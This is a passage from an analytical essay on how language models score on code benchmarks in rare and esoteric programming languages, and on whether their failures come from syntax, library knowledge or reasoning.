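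Similarity to Python can't explain the Haskell results, though. Haskell is a purely functional language, in which a variable keeps the value it first receives. The Python loop that keeps adding to `total` has no direct equivalent in ordinary Haskell, so a programmer has to use recursion or a function that combines the items of a list. On McEval-Hard, GPT-4o solved 54% of the Haskell tasks and o3-mini solved 84%, only five points below its Python score. In Python, o3-mini led GPT-4o by just 11 points. On HumanEval, it led by 23 points in Haskell and 6 in Python.

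### What reasoning training changes

o3-mini is a reasoning model, which means that its developers trained it to work through a problem at length before it answers. GPT-4o answers straight away. If that training had taught o3-mini to reason only in Python, the gap between Python and Haskell should have grown. It shrank, and so did the gap between Python and Racket, by between 3 and 14 points depending on the benchmark.

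However, o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in more than their reasoning, and the Qwen models do not show the same effect. Qwen 3 reasons before it answers and Qwen 2.5 Coder does not, but both scored about 70% in Python on McEval-Hard, and Qwen 3 scored slightly lower in Haskell, at 27% against 32%. Qwen 2.5 Coder specializes in code and Qwen 3 is a general model, so knowledge of the languages may have mattered more than reasoning. The Gleam results give some support to this. o3-mini scored lower than GPT-4o in Gleam on all three benchmarks, so whatever helped it in Haskell did not help in a language with so little training data.

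A cleaner comparison keeps the model the same and changes only how much it reasons. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, gave 24 open models the same contest problems in 12 widely used languages. They restricted the main comparison to problems published between February and May 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. They ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at two settings for reasoning effort:

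| Reasoning effort | Python | Rust | Ruby | Kotlin | Scala | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 56.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 55.8% | 42.2% | 53.1% |
| Medium | 71.1% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 67.8% |

More reasoning raised the score by about 15 points in Python and by 12 to 17 points in the other four languages in the table. At the medium setting, the model came within about a point of its Python score in eight of the other 11 languages. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that its reasoning works only in Python, at least for languages it knows well. (None of the 12 is as rare as Racket.)

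Another model in the study, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, did almost the opposite, solving 64% of the problems in Python, 44% in C++, 12% in Go and 3% in Rust. Rust is not a rare language, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without reasoning training, solved 25% in Rust and 28% in Python. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the Nemotron model's drop to a lack of explicit training in several languages and call the broader pattern Python overfitting.

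This is the best example so far of a skill that seems limited to one language, but the cause is uncertain. A model trained in long reasoning only with Python answers might have learned to reason in Python. It might also have learned to finish with Python code, or have trouble reading the input in other languages. The team warns that formatting failures can look like problem-solving failures. GPT-OSS-120B shows that reasoning training does not always have this effect.

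### Scores since then

Models have improved so much that results from 2024 and 2025 don't show how high scores are today. It is harder to tell how scores in rarer languages now compare with those in common ones, because many newer benchmarks use different tasks for each language.

On *AutoCodeBench* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% in Elixir, 68.9% in Racket and only 40.3% in Python. Yet Elixir has about 120,000 public repositories against Python's 26.5 million, according to HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages*. Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, by Elixir's creator José Valim, credits features of the language, such as data that never changes once created, which makes code easier to follow. Such features may help, but Valim has an interest in promoting the language. Easier Elixir problems would produce the same result,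 and even Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model, did better in Elixir than in Python.

Comparing two models on the same problems in the same language makes the benchmark more informative. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 27.6% in Python and 11.7% in Racket. Claude Opus 4 was 13 points ahead of it in Python and 57 points ahead in Racket. The difference between those leads is partly due to the problems, since an easier set leaves a strong model more room to pull ahead. But the small model scored much lower in Racket than in Python, while the large model scored much higher. Racket's disadvantage evidently depends a great deal on the model.

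*Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same problems in every language. When a model's direct attempt fails, the paper's system lets it solve the problem in another language and translate the answer, so the scores are higher than one unaided attempt would give. Even with this help, GPT-4.1-mini solved 80% of a set of LeetCode problems in Python but only 38% in Erlang. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, solved 95% in Python, 89% in OCaml, 82% in Haskell and 78% in Erlang. Both models date from 2025, and the gap between Python and Erlang was 42 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

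The clearest trend for the models of 2026 comes from tests on whole software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to edit code to fix 500 real problems reported in Python projects. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 such problems from 42 projects in nine other widely used languages. Its developer, Kabir Khandpur, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which fixed 43% of the multilingual problems, compared with 63% of the Python ones.

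Claude Opus 5 had reached 89.5% on the multilingual benchmark by July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 96.6% in November, according to Anthropic figures listed in LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*. Vals AI, an evaluation company, published Opus 5's results on the Python benchmark by difficulty, which work out to about 97% overall. The gap between the two benchmarks therefore shrank from 20 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to roughly 7 for Opus 5, and it can be at most 3.4 points for Fable 5.2.

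Some of the narrowing was bound to happen as the Python scores approached 100%. The two benchmarks also contain different problems, the test set-ups differed, and models doing this work can run the code and correct their mistakes. Above all, the nine languages are widely used ones like Java, Go and Rust. The results show that strong models are no longer Python specialists in any serious sense, but they don't show how well those models handle languages with little training data, such as Gleam.

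Differences between languages in this kind of work had little to do with scarcity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 58% of the Rust problems but only 35% of those in JavaScript and TypeScript, which have far more public code. These figures are imprecise because each language had only about 43 problems, and some projects are harder to work on than others. Average success rates also varied in *SWE-Nexus* (2026), another set of tasks from software projects, from 12.7% in JavaScript to 37.1% in Java, with Python in between. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

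On *DevBench* (2026), which covers six common languages, most models scored highest in Python. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.1% in Python but only 9.9% in C#. Because C# is a major commercial language and the model scored far higher in the other five, a problem with the format of its answers seems a more likely cause than ignorance of C#. Low scores in a single language need to be checked for such problems before anyone treats them as evidence about reasoning.

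### A gentle slope, then a cliff

Scores hold up fairly well over an enormous range of training data, then drop sharply near the bottom. Racket has roughly a thousandth as many public repositories as Python, and GPT-4o scored 64% on MBPP in Racket, 21 points lower than in Python. Gleam has about an eighth as many repositories as Racket, and GPT-4o's score there was another 43 points lower. The ratio between Racket and Gleam was larger when the model's training data ended, since most of the Gleam repositories came later, but it was still far smaller than the ratio between Python and Racket.

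One would expect such a threshold if models need some minimum exposure to a language before they can apply their other skills to it. A program has to parse before it can pass any test, and most of the failed programs in Gleam and MoonBit did not parse. Once a model has learned the grammar and the common library functions, another gigabyte of code may add little to what it already knows from other languages. Intrinsic difficulty explains the threshold poorly, because Giagnorio and colleagues chose Gleam and MoonBit as general-purpose languages that share much of their syntax and semantics with mainstream ones. A competent programmer could learn enough of either in minutes to compute the volume of a cube.

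The steep drop in Gleam scores is the most dramatic result in the data, but it is weak evidence for syntax-bound reasoning because these models plainly did not know Gleam. Haskell is a fairer test, since the models had seen a reasonable amount of it and it requires a different style of programming from Python. The strict claim predicts a large drop there. On McEval-Hard, GPT-4o and the two Qwen models lost between 24 and 43 points, while o3-mini lost only five. A large drop in Haskell is therefore not inevitable for language models, but the scores alone can't show whether the three weaker models lacked the right algorithm or just couldn't write it correctly in Haskell.

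## How do models do in esoteric languages when they only write code?

Unlike Gleam and MoonBit, which are rare but otherwise ordinary, esoteric languages are both rare and strange. The lowest scores on them come from EsoLang-Bench, which Sharma and Chopra published in March 2026 and revised in May. Models have to solve each of its 80 problems in five languages: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare.

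The problems fall into four tiers of 20. An Easy problem might be to reverse a string, and a Medium one to compute a factorial. Hard problems include counting the primes up to a given number. Extra-Hard problems include the Josephus problem, which is to find who is left when people standing in a circle drop out at regular intervals. Sharma and Chopra set the tiers by the complexity of the algorithm before they ran any model. Each program reads and prints text, and it passes only if its output exactly matches the expected output on all six tests.

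The prompt contains about 80 to 140 lines of documentation, including every instruction in the language, some worked examples and a list of common mistakes. The model cannot search the web or run anything. According to the May version, it doesn't see the tests either, but the March version's prompt template included them. The May version names five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

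### How Brainfuck works, and its four companions

Brainfuck's memory cells all start at zero, and a pointer marks the current one. The eight commands work like this:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell, or subtract 1 |
| `,` | Read one character of input into the current cell |
| `.` | Print the current cell as a character |
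| `[` | If the current cell is zero, skip past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current cell is not zero, go back to the matching `[` |

Sharma and Chopra give the following program as a model's first attempt at adding two integers:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

Computers store characters as numbers, so "5" is 53 and a space is 32. On the input "5 7", the program does this:

| Commands | What happens | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
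|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads the "5" | 53 | 0 |
| `>,` | Steps right and reads the space | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]` | Moves cell 1 into cell 0, one unit at a time | 85 | 0 |
| `<.` | Steps left and prints character 85, which is "U" | 85 | 0 |

The answer should be "12". The trace printed with the program shows different outputs, which these commands could not have produced. Adding one cell to the other is the right idea, but the program never reaches the 7, and it adds character codes instead of values. A correct program has to skip the space and subtract 48 from each code to get the digit. It then has to split 12 into "1" and "2", which means dividing by ten in a language whose only arithmetic is adding or subtracting one.

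Befunge-98 lays its program out on a grid, and the point of execution can travel in any of four directions. It keeps its data on a stack, a pile of numbers that the program adds to and takes from at the top. This line prints "Hello World!":

```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The quotation marks put the letters on the stack. Moving right, the program copies the top letter (`:`), jumps over the comma (`#`) and reaches `_`, which sends it back to the left if there is still a letter to print. On the way back, it runs the comma, printing the letter, then jumps over the colon and turns round at `>`. Once the letters run out, `_` sends the program right to `@`, where it stops. A programmer must therefore track what the same few characters do in each direction.

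In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. To print "A", a programmer writes 65 in binary, with spaces for the zeros and tabs for the ones. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions, so programmers have to build even the numbers by combining functions. In Shakespeare, the variables are characters in a play and the dialogue changes their values. The sample program prints an "H" by having Romeo tell Juliet "You are 72. Speak your mind."

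### The scores

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and all 80 in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 9 out of 80 (11.2%). Models solved only Easy-tier problems in these languages, and none in Whitespace. When Sharma and Chopra drew eight programs per problem, with more randomness, every leading model still scored zero in three of the five esoteric languages.

The Python and JavaScript scores rule out the explanation that the problems themselves were too hard. The abstract of the first version compared the esoteric scores with the 85–95% that models reach on HumanEval and MBPP, which contain different problems. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) gives coding agents the problems from the esoteric-language tests and describes these problems as short tasks that an introductory course could set.

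The March version has a breakdown by language. The table shows how many of the 80 problems the best model solved under each condition:

| Language | Documentation only | With three solved examples | With interpreter feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Brainfuck | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 Thinking. The May version replaces three of the five with newer models and uses a different sampling temperature, yet its top score and two of its significance tests match the March ones to the last digit. New runs would almost never produce such exact matches, so at least some of the May figures probably come from the March runs. They are safest to read as results for models from around the start of 2026.

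In the feedback condition, the benchmark's software runs the program on all six tests and returns the input, the expected output, the actual output and any error message. The model can then revise its program up to five times. With feedback, GPT-5.2 went from solving 2 problems to 9 in Befunge-98, a statistically significant gain, and from 2 to 5 in Brainfuck. This feedback shows how the language behaves, so we would expect a gain if the model lacked knowledge of the language. It also reveals the six tests, so the model could write a program that recognizes the six inputs and prints stored answers, but in Brainfuck that would often be harder than writing one that solves the problem.

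Two more elaborate set-ups did no better. In one, a separate model call criticized each failed program in words. In the other, one call wrote the algorithm in pseudocode, an informal outline not tied to any programming language, and another translated it into the esoteric language. If the models had mainly been failing to find an algorithm, the planning step should have helped. But GPT-5.2 solved 4 problems in Brainfuck and 7 in Befunge-98 with it, fewer than with plain feedback. The difficulty seems to have been in turning the plan into working code, though a model that reasons before it answers may already make a plan without a separate step.

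The break between Easy and Medium looks like a limit on reasoning, and the March version interpreted it that way, as the point where matching simple patterns stops being enough. But the tiers reflect how complex the algorithm is, and that can be a poor guide to the work it takes in Brainfuck. One Medium problem is to replace the spaces in a text with underscores. This program does it:

```
,[>++++[<-------->-]+<[>>++++[<<++++++++>>-]<<.[-]>-<]>[->++++++++++[<+++++++++>-]<+++++.[-]]<,]
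```

The program subtracts 32 from each character, so that a space becomes zero. Then it either prints an underscore or restores the character and prints that. It never has to read or print a number, which arguably makes the task easier than adding two integers, a problem in the Easy tier. A complex algorithm therefore can't explain why a model fails here, and the sharp break in results at the tier boundary is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems.

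### Whitespace and the missing visible characters

Every model scored exactly zero, which suggests that something other than difficulty is involved. In March, Sharma and Chopra thought that tokenizers, which split text into the units a model works with, might be damaging the spaces and tabs. By May they had checked and found that current tokenizers keep spaces, tabs and line breaks distinct, and exactly reproduced a correct program that the team supplied.

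The models instead kept writing visible text. Even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, they typically began with an English introduction or a code-block marker, and the interpreter rejected the result. The rejection is odd because Sharma and Chopra describe Whitespace as ignoring all other characters. A more lenient interpreter might not have run these programs correctly either, since the spaces in an English sentence also count as commands. Still, a score of zero caused by visible text is weak evidence about whether a model can reason in Whitespace.

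The zero is even stranger because the three solved Whitespace examples were for tasks that are also among the 80 problems: printing "Hello World", adding two integers, and summing the numbers from 1 to N. A model could have scored 3 out of 80 by copying them, unless the team withheld each example when its own problem came up.

### Do examples in the prompt help?

The three examples added an average of 0.8 percentage points across all models and languages, which is not statistically significant. In a second abstract, Sharma and Chopra concluded that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not teach it anything new. In the March figures, the effect varied by model. With the examples, GPT-5.2 went from 2 problems solved to 7 in Befunge-98, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 4 to 3. The models solved so few problems that a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

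*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports much larger gains in other languages. It tested models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815, and found that they could write some correct programs when given documentation and a few examples. It then tried examples written by a model, which people checked by hand before adding the correct ones to later prompts. With verified solutions by DeepSeek as examples, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on the paper's own test set, EsoEval, and accuracy in Minipy rose from 51% to 65% on HumanEval.

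The difference may be because Pyth's commands do much the same things as Python's, so the examples only had to connect them to something the models already knew. Pyth also has much the same numbers, strings and lists as Python, but it looks nothing like it. LMU's *Esoteric Languages*, teaching notes from a university computer science department, lists Pyth with GolfScript and Jelly among languages for writing extremely short programs. The whole program for adding up a list is `sQ`, where `Q` stands for the input and `s` for the sum. The models coped with this very unfamiliar notation once they had examples of it, which is some evidence against the view that their reasoning depends on familiar syntax.

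The examples in the workshop paper were also chosen to resemble the problem at hand, whereas Sharma and Chopra used the same three for every problem in a language. The Pyth examples came from the test set that the models were scored on, so some of the gain may reflect near-duplicates among the problems. Models that already solve a sixth of the problems can also build on what they know, while a model that cannot produce a valid program at all may need far more than three examples.

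### From "genuine reasoning" to unfamiliar languages

Between March and May, Sharma and Chopra weakened the claim they draw from these scores. They opened their first abstract by claiming that high scores on coding benchmarks "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning", and presented the esoteric languages as a way to tell the two apart. In the revised version, they describe the benchmark as a measure of how well models apply their problem-solving to languages outside their training data. They also promised in the first version a test that mimics how people learn a language, but in the revision they make no claim about how a typical programmer would do.

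The revised claim is much easier to defend, since a model that didn't know the language would score as low as one that relied on memorization. Solving a problem doesn't prove that a model can reason either, although the March version treated it as proof. For example, the first Brainfuck problem is to print "Hello World!", and the documentation in the prompt includes a Hello World program.

### Rare languages or hard languages?

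Even the weaker claim depends on scarce training data being the main cause of the low scores, but the scores do not rise consistently with the number of repositories. Models scored best in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories under its GitHub topic tag, and scored zero in Whitespace, which has 125. Brainfuck has 2,028 but comes second, and models solved a couple of problems in Shakespeare, which has 11. In March, Sharma and Chopra described a sharp boundary at around 200 repositories, below which models scored almost nothing, but Befunge-98 is well below that boundary by the May counts.

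The repository counts may be unreliable. Tagging is optional, and a repository tagged "brainfuck" may contain an interpreter written in C and little Brainfuck. Models also learn from web pages and forums. The Esolang wiki describes Brainfuck and Befunge as probably the most popular esoteric languages, so models may have trained on far more material about Befunge than the count of 86 repositories suggests. If so, scarce training data could still explain the results, but the repository counts would not be good evidence for that explanation.

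The languages' built-in features better explain the top of the table. Befunge-98 has one command that reads a whole number and another that prints one, so `&&+.@` reads two integers, adds them, prints the total and stops. Brainfuck has neither command, and Sharma and Chopra found that most of the Brainfuck failures, across all the systems they tested, were on problems that involve reading or printing decimal numbers. This difficulty is intrinsic to the language, but it does not explain the Whitespace results. Whitespace also has commands for reading and printing numbers, and apart from its notation it is quite conventional, so the notation seems to be the obstacle.

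The addition problem shows that a problem can require different reasoning in Python and in Brainfuck, contrary to what Sharma and Chopra argued in March. They also argued that all five languages can express any computation, which is true but shows only that a solution exists. These languages are hard on purpose.

In the May version, Sharma and Chopra respond to this objection by arguing that difficulty alone can't explain single-digit scores on beginners' exercises, because models have solved much harder problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and other systems have improved on long-standing results in mathematics and found faster ways to multiply matrices.

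The objection was about hard languages, and olympiad results show only that AI can solve hard problems. An olympiad problem is difficult because someone has to find the right idea, and the systems that solved those problems worked in suitable notations, often with a checker to test each attempt. A beginner's exercise in Brainfuck is difficult because it takes a long series of tiny steps that must all be correct, even though it needs no clever idea. A superb mathematician writing Brainfuck on paper would have the same trouble. The errors add up, as small gaps in knowledge do. A model that gets each command right 97% of the time will get a program of 100 commands entirely right only 5% of the time.

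Two other arguments in the reply are more relevant. The first is that models do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust, which shows that moderate scarcity does little harm. But Rust is far less strange than Befunge-98 and also has far more public code, so the comparison can't separate the effects of scarcity and strangeness. Sharma and Chopra also cite a study in which models had to recognize a property of mathematical functions built up in layers. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect at a depth of 2 to about 0.2 at a depth of 100. They stress that this decline was gradual, unlike the sudden drop to zero in Whitespace and Unlambda. They are right about those two languages, where most programs failed before they could run. For Brainfuck, though, the study counts against their argument, because a steady decline with the number of steps would produce very low scores on long programs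 that have to pass every test.

Sharma and Chopra concede that establishing the cause would take something like their proposed experiment, in which copies of a model see different amounts of an artificial mini-language in training. The language would be equally hard for every copy, so any difference in their scores would have to come from the difference in training.

### When people switch languages

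Human programmers also struggle in a new language. Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020), in *Here We Go Again*, examined 450 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow that related one language to another. In 276 of them (61%), the person asking had carried over a wrong assumption from a language they already knew. People who understand a feature have less reason to ask about it, so this figure doesn't measure how often programmers are wrong. Wrong assumptions were common even between languages as similar as Kotlin and Java, where 24 of 30 questions contained one, compared with 15 of 30 for Python and C++.

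The team also interviewed 16 professionals with between 5 and 31 years of experience, all of whom had recently switched languages. Some of their trouble came from habit, such as typing `a[1]` for the first item of a list in a language that counts from zero. They had more difficulty with features unlike anything they knew. A C# programmer learning Rust had to rethink solutions that had always worked, because Rust tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data. A Python programmer was still unsure what counted as a statement in SAS, a statistics language, after using it for several weeks. Earlier experiments that Shrestha and colleagues review found that previous experience could help as well as hurt. Programmers who had solved a problem in Lisp, Pascal or Prolog found it easier to solve in another of the three.

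This doesn't mean that experienced programmers had only memorized their first language. But it doesn't show how large a drop in performance would be normal, because Shrestha and colleagues did not score anyone's programs and studied only practical languages. Their programmers also learned on the job, with cheat sheets, other people's code and a computer to test their own code on.

The closest thing to a human result on EsoLang-Bench is that one of its creators wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, starting from the same documentation the models received. The documentation was therefore enough for at least one determined person, which counts against the idea that the tasks are impossibly hard. But Sharma and Chopra do not report how long this took, and that person could run and correct each program, while models in the basic condition could not run their code before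 submitting it.

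## Do failed programs show bad syntax or a bad algorithm?

A program can fail at several points. The language's parser may be unable to read it. If it parses, the compiler may reject it for calling a function that doesn't exist or using a value of the wrong type. If it compiles, it may crash, or finish and print the wrong answer. All of these failures score zero, although they are evidence of different weaknesses in the model.

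The stage at which a program fails also depends on its language. An undeclared variable stops a Rust program from compiling, whereas a Python program runs until it reaches that line and then crashes. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, therefore studied only four compiled languages when they analysed 86,726 failed programs by seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Even so, 68% of the Rust failures were compile errors, compared with 46% of the Java failures. They attribute the large number in Rust to its stricter compiler. They left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, the failures most likely to involve a bad algorithm, because explaining those means working out what the program was supposed to do.

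### Where the line falls

Giagnorio and colleagues count a failure as syntactic only if the program doesn't parse. Every other failure is semantic, even if the compiler rejects the program. Here are four ways to get the sum of a list wrong in Gleam:

| Mistake | What happens | Label | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing `for x in numbers:` | Gleam has no `for` loop, so the program does not parse | Syntactic | Grammar |
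| Calling `list.sum(numbers)` | The compiler finds no such function (the real one is `int.sum`) | Semantic | Knowledge of the library |
| Adding decimals with `+` | The compiler reports a wrong type (Gleam uses `+.` for decimals) | Semantic | Knowledge of the types |
| Starting from the second number | The program prints the wrong total | Semantic | The algorithm, or a slip |

Two of the three semantic mistakes come from gaps in the model's knowledge of Gleam. A high share of syntax errors is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't know a language well, but a low share is not good evidence that it does.

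### How many programs parse

About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntactic, as were up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In the high- and low-resource languages, the share was typically under 10%. Java was an exception at about 30%, perhaps because a Java program has so many required parts. But GPT-4o fails only 16% of HumanEval problems in Java, so a 30% share would mean that about 5% of all its Java programs don't parse, compared with about 62% in Gleam.

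That figure comes from a rough calculation, which also gives a pass rate for the programs that do parse. GPT-4o passes 7.6% of HumanEval in Gleam and fails the other 92.4%. If two-thirds of the failures do not parse, then:

```
share that does not parse:     2/3 × 92.4% = 61.6%
share that parses:             100% − 61.6% = 38.4%
pass rate among those:         7.6 / 38.4 = about 20%
```

Syntax errors can't account for the whole gap between GPT-4o's Python and Gleam scores. If the Gleam programs that didn't parse had passed as often as the others, the Gleam score would still have been only about 20%, while 91% of all its Python programs pass.

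The calculation can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from bad reasoning. Many of the programs that parse probably come from trivial tasks like computing the volume of a cube, so 20% may be too high an estimate for the programs that don't parse. On the other hand, four in five of the programs that parse still fail, and some of those may have sound algorithms but misuse Gleam's library or types.

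The low syntactic share in Racket needs the same caution. Racket's grammar requires little more than balanced parentheses, so a program that calls Python's `len` still parses. GPT-4o failed 68% of McEval-Hard in Racket and 22% in Python. If a tenth of the Racket failures were syntactic, about 61% of its Racket programs parsed and then failed. Even if every problem it failed in Python was beyond it in any language, about 39% of its Racket attempts would still be well-formed programs that failed on problems it could solve in Python. The three explanations give different reasons for these failures, and the label "semantic" doesn't help to choose between them.

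### Brainfuck programs that run and Whitespace programs that don't

Sharma and Chopra separate compile errors, crashes and wrong output. When the models got no examples or feedback, all their Whitespace programs failed to compile, as did 88% to 95% of the Unlambda programs by o4-mini, Gemini and Qwen. In Brainfuck, only 12% to 20% failed to compile, while 55% to 65% ran and printed the wrong output. Befunge-98 showed a similar pattern. They conclude that models fail to learn the syntax of the rarest languages, whereas in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 they know enough syntax but can't translate the algorithm into the available commands.

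The high compile rate in Brainfuck is weak evidence that the models had learned the language. Brainfuck's only grammar rule is that square brackets must match, so almost any text without brackets is a valid program. Shakespeare has a strict grammar, and models often broke it by giving lines to characters they had not introduced. The compile rate depends on how strict the grammar is, as well as on how well the model knows the language.

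Sharma and Chopra say that the programs with wrong output implement the wrong algorithm, but also that the model typically recognizes the right algorithm and mistranslates it. One of their examples is pointer arithmetic that is off by one. Suppose a program should use the loop `[->>+<<]` to move a number from cell 0 to cell 2. If the model leaves out the last `<`, the first pass ends on cell 1 instead of cell 0, and the loop stops because cell 1 holds zero. If cell 0 started at 3, it now holds 2, and cell 2 holds 1.

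This looks more like a failure to track the pointer than a failure of reasoning, because the plan is right and the model may have the meaning of each command right too. A model that can't track the pointer reliably can't program well in Brainfuck, but Python programmers hardly need this skill, since they refer to values by name. This error is therefore poor evidence that a model has reasoning skills in Python that it can't use in other languages.

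Intrinsic difficulty best explains pointer mistakes, but it is unclear how common they are. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their categories are too coarse to tell these mistakes apart from others.

### A finer classification in Cangjie

The most detailed breakdown of failures comes from a study of Cangjie, a general-purpose language released in 2024 for apps on the HarmonyOS operating system. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated 248 Python tasks into Cangjie by hand. They used all 164 HumanEval problems and 84 tasks from ClassEval, which asks for a whole class (data bundled with the functions that work on it). They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE-4.5, Kimi K2 and two Qwen3 models, first with the task alone and then with a syntax sheet of about 2,100 tokens. Two language models labelled each failure by the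 first problem found, and their labels agreed about 99% of the time.

| First problem found | Task alone (1,414 failures) | With syntax sheet (944 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax from another language | 83.9% | 30.0% |
| Library function that does not exist or is misused | 12.4% | 34.6% |
| Wrong type, or a change to a fixed value | 2.6% | 16.3% |
| Duplicate definition | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Crash | 0.4% | 0.7% |
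| Wrong output | 0.6% | 9.2% |

A typical habit carried over from other languages was writing `if x > 0:` without the parentheses that Cangjie requires. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the algorithm and just can't write a program that compiles. The task's figures don't establish this on their own. A program that fails to compile never runs, so any fault in its algorithm stays hidden and the 0.6% is only a minimum.

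The syntax sheet provides better evidence because it let many more programs reach the tests. The published pass and compile rates imply the following totals for the six models:

| Tasks and prompt | Programs | Compiled | Passed | Passed, as a share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, task alone | 984 | 77 | 66 | 86% |
| HumanEval, with sheet | 984 | 526 | 480 | 91% |
| ClassEval, task alone | 504 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
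| ClassEval, with sheet | 504 | 107 | 64 | 60% |

On HumanEval, the number of programs that compiled grew almost sevenfold, and the share of compiled programs that passed rose slightly. If the programs with bad syntax had also had bad algorithms, that share should have fallen. The sheet explains how to write Cangjie, not how to solve the problems, so the models must have already had working algorithms for most of these tasks. This is strong evidence that the failures came from missing language knowledge, at least on easy and well-known problems. Nearly half of the HumanEval programs still didn't compile, and some of those may also have bad algorithms.

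The ClassEval results are less clear. With the sheet, 40% of the programs that compiled still failed, so syntax was not the only obstacle. The same models' scores on these tasks in Python would show how much of this failure rate is due to Cangjie.

Adding a correct Python solution to the prompt, along with the sheet, lowered GPT-5's HumanEval score from 64.0% to 44.5% and the share of its programs that compiled from 67.1% to 45.1%. Cheng and colleagues think the Python code made the model more likely to use Python idioms that are invalid in Cangjie. GPT-5 was evidently biased towards Python's syntax in some sense, but the bias affected how it wrote the program, since the prompt already contained the algorithm.

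The form of the help mattered a lot. When the prompt contained automatically retrieved passages from Cangjie's documentation or public code instead of the sheet, foreign syntax still caused 57% to 61% of the failures. In Gleam and MoonBit, Giagnorio and colleagues found that five solved examples cut syntactic errors by 15%, while retrieved documentation cut them by 9%. If a model still can't write a language when given some of its documentation, it may have been given the wrong parts.

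### Supplying the algorithm

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving*, separated the two skills by experiment. They took correct solutions to 333 contest problems and used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to turn each solution into pseudocode. Ten models then wrote programs from either the problem or the pseudocode. Most were small open models from 2024, and GPT-4o-mini was the only commercial one. The table shows their average pass@1:

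| The model receives | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| Pseudocode for a solution | 75% | 66% | 46% |

Finding an algorithm was clearly a major obstacle in every language. But supplying the algorithm widened the gap between Python and Rust from 10 points to 29, when it should have narrowed the gap if finding an algorithm were the reason for Rust's lower scores. Some widening was expected, because many of the problems had been too hard for the models in any language, which kept all the scores low. Even so, the models can't have lost those 29 points by failing to find an algorithm, because they had been given one.

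When given pseudocode, GPT-4o-mini scored 11 points lower in Rust than in Python on easy problems and 39 points lower on hard ones. The gap between languages can therefore widen with difficulty even when the model doesn't have to find the algorithm. This makes the wider gaps on McEval-Hard weaker evidence that reasoning depends on familiar syntax.

In one problem, the pseudocode counts down through a list until the position falls below zero. Positions in Rust are normally unsigned integers, which can't be negative, so subtracting 1 from 0 can crash the program. Only Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, whose full and compressed versions were the strongest models tested, converted the position to a type that allows negative numbers. Giagnorio and colleagues would count such a crash as a semantic error, even though the algorithm was correct.

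The method doesn't perfectly isolate knowledge of the language. The pseudocode leaves out types, so the model has more decisions to make in Rust than in Python. Models also sometimes misread the pseudocode. For example, GPT-4o-mini did worse on 16 of the Python problems when it was given the pseudocode.

### Would a valid program have been a correct one?

Another experiment uses constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the language's rules as the model writes. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applied this to TypeScript, where 94% of open models' compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. Enforcing the type rules more than halved the compile errors but raised the number of correct programs by only 3.5% to 5.5%. A model that had solved 50% of the problems would then solve about 52% or 53%.

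Other tests of constrained generation had mixed results. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) enforced only the grammar and raised the C++ score of Dream-7B, a small model, from 25.6% to 33.5%. Across its benchmarks, the gains were larger on tasks that required little reasoning. But in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), models produced correct TypeScript more often without type constraints than with them. The paper's explanation is that constraints help only when they fit how the model tends to write.

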